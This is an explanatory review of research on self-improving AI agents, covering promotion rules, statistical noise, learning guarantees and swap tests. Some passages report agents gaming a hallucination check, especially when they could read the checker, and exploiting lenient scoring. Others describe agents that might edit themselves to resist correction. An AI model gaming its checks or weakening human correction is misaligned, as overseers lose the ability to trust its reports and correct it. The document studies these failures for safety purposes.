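When evaluators are fixed within each epoch, Theorem 1 applies to each epoch separately, under the same restrictive assumptions, but not to the whole run, because the goal changes between epochs. A drop in score when an evaluator is replaced may therefore mean only that the new evaluator is stricter. To decide whether an agent such as B is worse than A, the system has to compare them under the same evaluator.

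The gains were clearest in paper writing, where no automatic test exists. At similar search costs, a panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from the new system's writer and 21.8% of those from a baseline with a fixed evaluator. One of the reviewers came from the new system, but the other three also accepted its papers more often. No human experts judged the papers. The result therefore shows that the writer satisfied a wider range of automated reviewers, which may not mean it wrote better science.

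The coding results are less conclusive. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the new system's agent solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) and the baseline's agent solved 21 (75.0%). The system had also created its winning agent before it found a useful code reviewer. All the earlier reviewers accepted nearly every patch, including those that failed the tests, so Iacob and colleagues conclude that these reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The advantage may have come from edits to code that the coder and reviewer shared, or from chance.

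Changing evaluators can also correct a known bias. The baseline's reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. After replacing a reviewer, the new system collected the AI-written papers that reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer that accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates. Its accuracy on the anchor, which contained only human-written papers, was 80%, compared with 84% for the best earlier reviewer in the same run. The search accepted the lower score because the anchor couldn't measure the bias.

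## Changes that raise the score and weaken later learning

A system can also end up worse off by accepting a change that raises its score. In the running example, E scores three points more than A, but its retry code makes later changes harder. Suppose each later edit adds 1 point to A's line but only 0.7 to E's. If only the final agent's score counts, E is the worse choice when more than 10 edits remain. If every version's score counts, E is worse when more than 20 remain. Wrongly accepting E is harder to notice than wrongly discarding B, because the run's record shows only rising scores.

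### The set of models an agent can reach

*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows that, in theory, a series of edits can remove any guarantee that an agent will learn from its data, even if each edit raises the agent's utility. The paper calls this conflict the utility-learning tension.

The agent learns by choosing, from a set of models, the one that best fits its training examples. It can also edit its learning procedure, its architecture, the set of models it can represent, the machine it runs on, and the rule that selects edits. In most cases, an edit affects the guarantee only by changing which models the agent can choose from.

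The capacity, or VC dimension, of a set of models is the largest number of examples to which the set can give every possible combination of yes and no labels. For example, the signs of polynomials of degree k in one variable can label k + 1 points in any way, so their capacity is k + 1. With 150 training examples, polynomials of degree 149 can match any labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the agent has learned anything.

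If the capacity is K, roughly (K + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to guarantee, with probability 1 − δ, that the chosen model's error is within ε of the best in the set. This holds for any source of data, as long as the examples are drawn independently from the same source as later cases. With ε and δ both at 0.05, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 5,200 examples for a capacity of 10 and 41,000 for a capacity of 100. If the capacity is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every source.

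Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that the guarantee survives self-modification if and only if the set of all models the agent could reach under its acceptance rule has finite capacity. In that case, one sample size is large enough for every model the agent might end up with. Otherwise, whatever the sample size, the agent can fail on some source of data.

The capacity limit has to apply to all versions of the agent taken together. An early version of the paper limited the capacity of each version of the agent separately, which isn't enough. An agent might contain only one fixed rule at a time, so that each version has a capacity of zero. But if its edits can reach every possible rule, and it keeps whichever rule fits the examples best, the whole process has unlimited capacity.

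A limit on code size would give a coding agent finite capacity. There are 2^L programs of L bits, and labelling L + 1 examples in every possible way would take twice that many, so capacity is at most L. For 10 kilobytes of code, L is 80,000, and a learning guarantee based on this bound would require far more tasks than the 60 or so that often guide these searches.

### An edit that helps now and removes the guarantee

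Suppose an agent starts by fitting straight lines, and each edit raises the degree of its polynomials by one. Its utility increases with how well it fits the training examples and includes a small bonus for capacity. The new polynomials include all the old ones, so the best fit can't get worse, and the bonus always rises. The agent can therefore prove from the data it already has that the next edit increases its utility. It accepts every edit, so it can reach polynomials of every degree. It is then no longer guaranteed to learn a problem that it could reliably have learned with straight lines.

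The bonus matters to this proof because, without it, an agent that already fitted its examples perfectly would gain nothing from a higher degree. Wang, Dorchen and Jin point out that even without a bonus, an agent can lose the guarantee if nothing limits its capacity. Their agent considers only the immediate increase in utility, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine looks further ahead and could refuse the same edit.

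An edit can also weaken later learning by restricting the agent's memory. Rules that answer yes for every whole number from some threshold upwards are easy to learn, since their capacity is 1. But an agent with only N possible memory states can finish training in at most N different states, so it can't represent every threshold, however many examples it sees. SICA's utility rewards lower cost, so an edit that saved money by restricting memory could count as an improvement.

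An agent may still learn well without the guarantee. Large neural networks often do well on new data despite their enormous capacity. Wang, Dorchen and Jin reply that a self-modifying agent may expand its capacity hundreds of times, and that the risk accumulates. That is plausible, but they have no measurements from large systems to support it. The theorem establishes what designers can promise in advance, and an agent may learn much more than that.

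### The two-gate test

Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose accepting an edit only if it passes two gates:

1. The error on a separate set of validation examples must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is a limit on the difference between measured and true error that holds for all permitted models at once, and τ is an extra margin.
2. The new models must belong to a collection that the designers fixed beforehand, whose capacity is no more than the amount of training data can support.

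The measured errors of the old and new models can each be off by at most ε, so every accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ. This also limits the number of edits. If the true error starts at 50%, the best permitted model has an error of 30%, and τ is 1 percentage point, the agent can accept at most 20 edits.

The first gate is stricter than the greedy rule. It would reject B and every other version that currently scores lower, and probably E too, since three points on 100 tasks is well within measurement error. But the learning guarantee depends only on the second gate. A system could enforce the capacity limit, allow B to become a parent, and apply the first gate only when replacing the deployed agent.

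The early version of the paper includes a simulation with 150 training examples, 60 validation examples and polynomials of up to degree 30. One agent accepted any increase in degree that didn't raise its training error, and its error on new examples was 40.9%. The agent with two gates had an error of 35.0%, which is about as low as possible because 35% of the labels were deliberately wrong.

These results are better evidence for validation than for the capacity limit. The limit of 31 seems to allow every degree in the simulation, while the losing agent never used validation examples. The formula for ε also contains a constant. The researchers set it to 0.10, which makes ε about 7.5 points here, so an edit has to lower the error by more than 15 points. With a constant of 1, an edit would have to lower the error by more than 150 points, which is impossible.

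### High scores before reinforcement learning

The best measurements of gains that harm later learning come from ordinary model training, where people made the training decisions and none of the models modified itself. These experiments still test whether the version that scores higher now will also be better after the next round of changes.

Developers often train reasoning models in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems itself, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Separate teams may run the two stages, with the first team choosing the model that scores highest after fine-tuning.

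In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of supervised fine-tuning affects later reinforcement learning. They varied the fine-tuning, ran reinforcement learning on the resulting models and measured accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. The experiments covered hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and used more than a million hours of GPU time.

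Repeating the same worked solutions eight times instead of twice raised the score after the first stage but lowered it after the second. Training on only the shortest solutions also raised the first score quickly, but often led to a worse final result than training on solutions of mixed length. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen3 well above the base model's, but more fine-tuning led to a worse result after reinforcement learning.

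Two other measurements predicted the final result better than the score did. One was the model's loss on held-out worked solutions, which measures how badly it predicts them. Many repetitions made this loss rise sharply even while the benchmark score improved, and models with a higher loss gained less from reinforcement learning. The other was pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct. The table shows how closely the ranking by each measurement matched the final ranking, where 1 is a perfect match:

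| What varied in the first stage | Model | Ordinary score | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and repetition | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and repetition | Mistral NeMo, 12 billion | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of solutions | Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of solutions | Mistral NeMo, 12 billion | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

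The last two rows have no held-out loss because it can be compared only between models trained on the same kind of data.

An example shows why pass@64 helps. Suppose model X always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Model Y always solves 30% of them, solves each of another 50% one time in ten, and never solves the remaining 20%. X's ordinary score is 50% and Y's is 35%, but Y's pass@64 is almost 80%. Reinforcement learning of this kind needs at least one correct attempt at a problem to learn from it, so it can learn from many more problems with Y.

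The ordinary score is still useful. Rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.78 mean that a model with a higher score usually did better in the end. Some repetition can also help. In most experiments, two passes through half the examples gave better results than one pass through all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues studied only mathematics and a single reinforcement-learning method, so the same measurements may not work for coding agents.

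For a self-modifying agent, the equivalent of pass@64 would be to run each version many times and count the tasks it solves at least once. That could reveal a version like Y, which succeeds occasionally and might succeed reliably after a later edit. But 64 runs per task would take a lot of compute, and this measurement concerns what a fixed training method can get out of a model. It doesn't show whether an agent writes better edits, the ability that metaproductivity describes.

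### Longer pretraining and more fragile models

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal in pretraining, the preceding stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions.

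Before fine-tuning, copies with more pretraining did better on every task tested. After fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on science questions. It performed about as well as a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

The saved copies came from a single run in which the learning rate, the size of each training step, was falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of training text. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. When they then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, predictions worsened more in models that had been pretrained longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning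 rate had the same effect.

A simplified linear model explains why. It learns the features of its data one at a time, starting with the largest. Learning a feature of size σ lowers the error by σ², but it also exposes that feature to noise in the weights, which raises the error by cσ, where c depends on the amount of noise and the size of the network. The net change in error is therefore (c − σ)σ. If c is 2, learning features of size 5, 3 and 1 changes the error by −15, −3 and +1. Without noise, learning the third feature would lower the error by 1, so it improves the current model even though it raises the error after the next modification.

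E resembles a model that has learned this third feature. Its checks and retries add three points if nobody changes the program again, but they also add code that each later edit could break.

Fine-tuning with smaller steps can avoid some of the damage, but the model may learn less of the new task. When Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each small model, long pretraining still worsened performance on the new task for two of six datasets and general text prediction for four.

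OLMo-7B, which has about seven times as many parameters as OLMo-1B, didn't show this effect at up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may need longer pretraining before the harm appears, or may avoid it. Springer and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Liu and colleagues in which models trained past convergence transferred better to new tasks. They see no contradiction with their own findings, because pretraining on web text rarely gets that far.

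### Short-horizon bias

An earlier paper, *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018), studied programs that tune the learning rate automatically. Testing a rate over a full training run takes a lot of computation, so these programs test it over perhaps 100 steps. The paper showed that such short tests favour rates that are far too low for the whole run.

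They explained the bias with a noisy quadratic, a bowl-shaped loss whose lowest point appears to shift randomly at every step. In a direction with curvature h, a step at learning rate α multiplies the expected squared distance from the true lowest point by (1 − αh)² and adds α²h²σ², where σ² is the variance of the shifts. A low rate reduces the added noise, which matters most in steep directions, but slows progress in shallow directions, where αh is already small.

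Suppose the loss has two parts. The steep part has a curvature of 1 and starts at 5. Noise keeps it at 5 if the rate is 1, but it falls to about 0.26 if the rate is 0.1. The shallow part has a curvature of 0.01, no noise and a starting value of 10. The table compares the total loss under two schedules:

| Step | Rate of 0.1 throughout | Rate of 1 until step 80, then 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
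| 20 | 9.9 | 11.7 |
| 40 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 80 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 8.4 | 2.3 |

A test at step 20 selects the low rate, although the other schedule ends with about a quarter of the low rate's loss. The low rate leads early because it suppresses noise, but the other schedule can suppress noise just as well at the end. Missed progress in the shallow direction takes much longer to make up.

Wu and colleagues ran a larger version with 1,000 directions and 250 steps. A schedule that minimised the loss at each next step finished with a loss of 63.86, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed settings and 4.25 for a schedule chosen to minimise the final loss. The bias toward short-term gains disappears when there is no noise, or when curvature and noise are equal in every direction.

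Real networks showed the same pattern. Wu and colleagues chose one learning-rate schedule for its results after 100 steps of training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and another for its results after 20,000. When both ran for 20,000 steps, the first ended with a training loss more than 1,000 times higher than the second. Adjusting the learning rate during training by looking five steps ahead also reduced the rate to very small values, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

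Removing the noise only from the look-ahead caused the opposite problem, with learning rates so high that training became unstable. Wu and colleagues suggest reducing the noise in training itself by using larger batches of examples, or rescaling the problem so that its curvature is similar in all directions. They did not test whether existing methods could do either well enough.

In another comparison, they followed each trial with 50 steps at a falling learning rate before measuring the loss, and higher rates then gave lower losses. The same happens in the example above. After 20 steps at each rate and another 20 at a rate of 0.1, the run that began with the high rate has a loss of 6.8, and the other has 9.5. This suggests that a system could allow A and B a repair edit each before comparing them, which would give B the chance to become D.

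*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines the learning rate's role in the problem that Springer and colleagues found. It cites research reporting that supervised fine-tuning works better when the learning rate does not fall during pretraining. If so, lowering the rate at the end of pretraining is another change that brings a quick gain but weakens later fine-tuning.

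### Testing whether a version can still learn

A more direct approach is to give each version something new to learn and measure how much it improves. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose this approach for safety. They call an agent teachable if people can still correct it after any edits it is allowed to make. An agent could keep behaving well on familiar tests while its edits gradually made corrections less effective. It might have a reason to make such edits if corrections lower its utility.

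An experiment with a small classifier illustrates the idea. One copy stopped training at a fixed budget, and another continued until its steps added up to 2.4 times as much. Their accuracy was similar, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the gap between test loss and training loss was 0.030 for the first copy and 0.058 for the second. After both received the same limited correction, the first improved by 0.0050 on held-out correction data and the second by 0.0044. This difference of 0.0006 is much smaller than the reported spread of more than 0.003 around each figure, so it is only weak evidence that the longer training made correction harder.

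For self-modifying agents, Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest rejecting any edit that would push this kind of improvement below a set minimum. The agent must not be able to rewrite the test that checks for this minimum.

In the running example, the system could have A and E each make the same ten changes to their own code, then compare how many of the resulting programs work. At the price Robeyns and colleagues paid per edit, these 20 trials would cost about $9,400, more than their entire run cost. The expense is easier to justify if the system keeps the working programs as possible parents.

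## Telling a useful loss from noise or damage

B's four-point loss could be a chance result, lasting damage or a temporary drop that comes with a better tool. A single score would be the same in all three cases, and the tests that could distinguish them need more tasks and runs than are practical for most systems.

### How little one score shows

If an agent solves half of 60 randomly chosen tasks, its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/60), or about 6.5 percentage points, so its true success rate could easily be 40% or 60%. If a second agent takes a separate set of 60 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 9.1 points. A three-point drop, or about two tasks, is hardly evidence of a real difference between the agents.

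Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces the noise in the comparison, because tasks that both solve or both fail cancel out. If a share d of n tasks changes result, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n). A typical edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine changes 13 results out of 58, so d is about 0.22 and the standard error on 60 shared tasks is 6.1 points. For a three-point drop to equal two standard errors, the system would need about 980 shared tasks, or about 2,200 separate tasks for each version, while SWE-bench Verified has only 500. Running each version several times per task reduces the noise from the agent's own randomness, but not the noise from having too few tasks.

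On 100 shared tasks, the standard error is about 4.7 points, so B's measured four-point loss could plausibly reflect a true difference anywhere from a 13-point loss to a 5-point gain. At an extra half point per edit, making up a 13-point loss would take 26 edits, compared with 8 for a four-point loss.

Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine make this problem worse by reserving their longest tests for top-ranked agents. That is a sensible way to find the best agent, but it leaves the size of a loss like B's uncertain.

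### Gains and losses that selection creates

Chen and colleagues calculate how many edits a greedy loop would accept if none of them made any difference. The loop scores the starting agent and N proposals on a fixed set of tasks, and accepts a proposal whenever it scores higher than the current version. All versions are equally good, and their scores differ only by independent random errors. The i-th version tested then has a 1 in i chance of scoring highest so far, so the expected number of accepted proposals is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1). For 99 proposals, that is 4.2. The recorded score rises with every acceptance, but true performance stays the same, and a fresh test would show no gain on average.

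The expected false gain is σ, the standard deviation of each version's error, multiplied by the expected maximum of N + 1 standard normal variables, which is 2.51 for 100 versions. If any two versions disagree on 22% of 60 tasks, σ is about 4.3 points, so the expected false gain with 100 versions is almost 11 points.

Selection also creates false losses. After those 99 proposals, an equally good version would score about 11 points below the current best on average. Before deciding whether to accept B's loss, the system should therefore retest A and B on tasks that weren't used to choose A, since some of the loss may disappear.

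Chen and colleagues treat their result as a reference point, not a limit. Errors on shared tasks are usually correlated, and if they were perfectly correlated, the loop would accept nothing. Still, the number of accepted edits is poor evidence of progress. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent. Its main run accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and two further runs accepted two and four. A loop without real improvement could easily produce those counts. The stronger evidence is that the main run's final agent also beat the starting agent on four benchmarks not used in the search.

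A direct check is to run the same loop with shuffled feedback, or with proposals that can't help, and see how much it appears to gain. Chen and colleagues found a control of this general kind in 17 of the 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement.

### A promotion rule with an error budget

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces REUSE, a rule for deciding when a new version should replace the current one. It is designed to limit mistaken replacements over a whole run in loops that keep using the same test tasks. Such a loop can promote a version that is no better because it picks the luckiest of several candidates, or because it runs so many tests that one eventually gives a false positive. Standard statistical corrections deal with both problems, but they assume that candidates don't come to fit the particular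 test tasks. In these loops they can, because the improver reacts to earlier results.

REUSE works as follows:

1. The improver develops its candidates on separate tasks. It learns whether REUSE promoted each candidate, but never sees a test score.
2. REUSE runs the candidate and the current version on the same test tasks and counts only those where the results differ. If the candidate wins n of M such tasks, REUSE calculates the chance of getting at least n heads in M tosses of a fair coin.
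3. It promotes the candidate only if that chance is below an allowance, which shrinks during the run.

In the running example, A wins 13 of the 22 tasks on which A and B differ. A fair coin flipped 22 times would land heads at least 13 times with 26% probability, so this result gives little reason to think B is worse.

At round t, after p promotions, the allowance for each comparison is

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

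Here α is the total error allowed for the run, K is the number of candidates per round, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds ended in a promotion. Because the test tasks can influence the improver only through the promotion decisions, REUSE can count every possible sequence of decisions and reserve part of α for each. Sun and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a real improvement, provided that the test tasks are a random sample and were not used in development.

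They tested the rule on a loop in which a small language model proposed changes to a program that classifies forest cover. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight proposals per round. They used 50,000 separate examples to judge whether each promotion was a real improvement. The table shows the results for 30 runs with 2,000 test examples:

| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions, all runs | True gain, points |
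|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring candidate | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Modelled on SICA | 12.3 | 72 | 6.36 |
| Modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine | 6.4 | 34 | 3.89 |
| Error budget split evenly over all possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

Under the worst rule in the study, 20.7% of promotions were false. Yet promoting the best-scoring candidate led to the same final gain as REUSE, so false promotions did little harm here. The main benefit of REUSE was to show which changes had really helped. The same language model wrote every proposal in this experiment, but false promotions could do more harm in a self-modifying agent, because a worse version would also write the next edit.

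REUSE also needs far more tasks than most coding-agent searches use. Suppose there is one candidate per round, α is 5%, and REUSE uses half of each allowance for this test and the other half to estimate the size of the gain. In the first round, a candidate that changes 13 of 60 results must win at least 12 of those 13. By round 50, after three promotions, the rule would require 36 wins without a loss, so even winning all 13 wouldn't be enough.

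Another approach, from *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, is to use fresh tasks for each comparison and add a margin for differences between the test and real use. Fresh tasks avoid the problem of reuse, but they run out quickly.

REUSE would reject B because B has no measured gain. As with the two-gate test, an archive could still use B as a parent. The guarantee for promoted versions would hold as long as the archive chose parents by their results on the development tasks.

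### Real gains on the wrong measure

More tasks reduce noise, but they don't help if the benchmark rewards the wrong thing, as the time-limited one does in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. Each edit in that paper's construction takes two tasks that the agent solves correctly but too slowly, and makes the agent solve one of them in time and fail the other. With ten tasks, the series of edits looks like this:

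| Edits so far | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Solved without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A greedy rule accepts every edit. REUSE could accept them too if there were enough similar tasks, because each edit does improve average performance under the time limit. The construction doesn't require an agent that tries to deceive its evaluator.

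In reverse, the same series is a run of useful losses, in which each step lowers the score but raises the number of tasks the agent can solve. A version that starts checking its work more carefully might show this pattern, and a greedy system would discard it.

The proposed remedy is to keep the short time limit for routine tests and occasionally repeat them with a much longer one, which would reveal tasks the agent can solve slowly. For B, this would show whether the agent can solve the 13 lost tasks with more time. It is still unknown how far scores under the two limits could diverge if the improver adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

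Fresh tasks don't remove a judge's bias either. Chen and colleagues show that an audit overstates the true gain by λ times the rise in the development judge's bias, where λ measures how much of that bias the auditor shares. If the development judge overrates long answers and this adds 10 points to the final version's score, an auditor with a λ of 0.5 would still give it 5 undeserved points. Using a different model as the auditor may not be enough. In one study they cite, a judge learned to accept wrong answers that judges from other model families also accepted.

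### Why a run's history cannot show a better improver

Even perfectly accurate scores for every version wouldn't show whether the improver had become better. Chen and colleagues give an example with two programs, here called P and Q, that both score zero. Any improver raises P's score by 10 points on average and Q's by 80, because P is harder to improve. If a run's early improver works on P and its later improver works on Q, the later one appears to be 70 points better, even though the two are equally good. Comparing only programs with equal scores wouldn't help, because P and Q have the same score.

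The improver and the program it edits change together. If each program always comes with its own improver, the run never shows what a different improver would have done with the same program. Chen and colleagues prove that, in this situation, any record of scores is consistent with an improver that makes no difference. Repeating the run only adds more records of the same kind. An improver can also seem to be getting worse when it is getting better, because gains may shrink as the agent approaches the maximum score.

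In the Huxley-Gödel Machine's experiments, the results of one part of a clade predicted the success of another, which is useful for choosing a parent. But a clade's good results don't establish that its agents write better edits, because the clade may do well because its programs are easy to improve.

A common experiment, used in the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablation, compares a run in which the improver can change with one in which it stays fixed. This tests whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run. It doesn't isolate the skill of a later improver, because the two runs soon have different programs to edit.

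### Swap tests

A swap test gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting program and budget. For example, A and B could each edit a copy of A, as suggested above. Their successors then attempt tasks that neither improver has used.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, ran an early version of this test. Their first improver was a short program that asked a language model for several better versions of some code and returned the best. They then had the improver rewrite itself, judging each new improver by how well it improved solutions to other problems. After four rounds, they gave a successful later improver and the original the same starting solutions to five new problems. The later improver did better on all five. On 3SAT, a standard logic problem, it reached 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the original. On a version of the quadratic assignment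 problem, which involves placing facilities to reduce transport between them, it reached 22.1%, compared with 20.6%.

Those results came from GPT-4. When GPT-3.5 or Mixtral wrote the edits, average performance fell as the improver rewrote itself, so self-editing did damage when the model was too weak. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver that is better at other problems is not necessarily better at improving itself.

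Srikanth and colleagues tested that second ability. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps of AIDE²'s main run and had two agents try to improve copies of it. These were the discovered agent itself and the human-designed research agent that had driven the main run. Each made three runs of 50 steps. The final scores averaged 0.780 when the discovered agent was the improver and 0.782 when the human-designed agent was.

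Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The discovered agent's average came close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other agent, so a shorter run might have favoured the discovered agent. But three runs each are too few to establish even that. Each research agent's search and the evaluation of what it finds both vary from run to run, so a lucky score can make a worse agent the starting point for later edits.

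*Hyperagents* contains the clearest positive result. It measures improvement@k, the gain in test score from a starting agent to the best of up to k agents that a fixed improver produces from it. Zhang and colleagues took improvers from earlier runs on paper review and robot training and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They picked promising improvers by how much each agent's descendants had gained over it, giving less weight to gains that took more edits.

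The first version of this experiment moved the whole agent to the new task, so the part that solves tasks changed along with the improver. An additional comparison separates the two. The table shows median gains after 50 edits in five runs, with 95% confidence intervals:

| What came from the earlier runs | Improvement@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) |
| Task-solving part only | 0.100 (0.0 to 0.560) |
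| Improver only | 0.620 (0.550 to 0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540 to 0.630) |

The first and third rows form a swap test that shows a large advantage for the later improver. However, the starting agent scored zero only because it wrote its answers in the wrong format. Much of the 0.620 may therefore come from one simple repair that the original improver usually failed to find. When Zhang and colleagues let the improvers keep changing for 200 edits, runs from the transferred agents reached 0.640 and runs from the original agent reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. The benefit may have been mostly speed, which matters more when few edits remain.

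In Chen and colleagues' census, 26 studies claim a better improver, but only 4 of them ran this test with matched budgets. Another 3 used identical starting points without stating that the budgets matched, 7 compared a changing improver with a fixed one, 9 made some other comparison and 3 made none. The four include STOP and a system called MetaRSI. MetaRSI's updated improver added 7.2 points to a copy of the starting system, while the original improver added 4.9.

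Cost explains part of the gap. If each of B's edits gains half a point more than each of A's, B would lead by five points after ten edits each in a swap test. On 100 tasks with the same turnover as before, the standard error is about 4.7 points, so one pair of runs couldn't reliably show that lead. Four pairs would reduce the standard error to about 2.3 points if their errors were independent. The four pairs would take 80 edits, which would cost about $38,000 at the price Robeyns and colleagues paid per edit, and differences between runs would raise that cost.

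### Losses outside the score

An edit can also do harm that coding benchmarks don't measure. In the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues warn that changes made only to raise a benchmark score could introduce security flaws or unwanted behaviour. If the benchmark leaves out safety and robustness, these problems could grow from one generation to the next. The agent's code could also become too complex for people to understand or control. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, recorded every change, and found no sign of harmful behaviour.

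AIDE² illustrates the problem with complexity. Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which parts of their best agent improve its performance and which are useless leftovers from earlier edits. One part lowers the rating of candidates with suspiciously high scores. When the researchers replayed its decisions on their held-out runs, it had never changed which candidate the agent chose.

Properties outside the score can also improve. In a separate test, AIDE²'s agents wrote code that had to run fast both in isolation and inside a larger program. The first agent's code gained speed only in isolation in 55% of cases, compared with 32% for the last agent's, although the search never selected for this improvement. With only 38 cases, the result is encouraging but not strong evidence.

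Sometimes the lower-scoring version is the better one. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its language model from inventing the results of tools it hadn't used, such as reports that all tests had passed. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without gaming the measure, while the agent with a perfect score had gamed it. Agents gamed the measure more often when they could read the code that checked for invented results.

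If B scored four points lower because it asked for permission before deleting files, a system that used only the score would record the same loss as before. Separate safety tests would help, with a minimum standard that agents must meet whatever their score. Readability is harder to test, but the trial edits suggested for comparing A and E could also help, especially if people make some of them.

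### Who approves a loss

Accepting B requires a forecast that its descendants will do better. If the agent that wrote the edit also makes the forecast and approves the change, it can justify almost any loss by promising a large enough gain later. Even an honest agent can go wrong, because an agent that misunderstands its own code will make bad edits and also misjudge them.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can propose changes to its prompts, tools and memory but can't edit the part of the system that approves them. That part rejects a change if the score falls by more than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, on either the development tasks or a held-out set, or if the cost exceeds 1.5 times that of the current version. The system holds any change that raises the score by more than 0.3 for a person to review, since a gain that large may be an error. The agent must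 also predict which problems each change will fix, and the system consults it less often if its predictions keep failing.

This rule would reject B's four-point loss. A three-point tolerance can also hide gradual damage. If each accepted version becomes the baseline for the next, ten edits that each lose just under three points could together lose almost 30. Also comparing each new version with a much older one would catch this.

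The Infinity Machine offers little evidence about how well such a gate works, because the gate tested only one change to the agent's own instructions and rejected it for its cost. In one run of the paper's research tasks, an agent wrote its own test with a score that pointed in the wrong direction. All the system's checks missed the error, including trial cases with known answers, a second agent that looked for flaws and a third that checked the final result. Ganesan also reports four cases in which agents exploited lenient scoring, usually within a single round.

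*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs a candidate that contains a copy of the gate and uses it to evaluate itself. The candidate works badly if the gate would accept it and well if the gate would reject it. Hiding the gate makes such a candidate harder to build but still doesn't guarantee correct decisions. A strict time limit defeats this construction because the candidate runs out of time while simulating the gate, but the score then once again leaves out slow successes.

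The proof doesn't cover gates that consult people. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a self-improving system a part that it can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. Their paper *Hyperagents* adds that such systems may eventually change too fast for people to review every edit.

Forecasts the system can check soon would make this easier. If B lost points only because its instructions describe the old tool, most of the 13 newly failed tasks should involve wrong line numbers, and correcting the instructions should recover many of them. The system can check the first prediction from existing logs and the second after one more edit. If the failures have nothing to do with line numbers, or the correction recovers none of them, damage is the more likely explanation. A forecast of faster growth over the next 20 edits can't be checked early, so a person has more reason to review the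 change before the system uses its budget on it.
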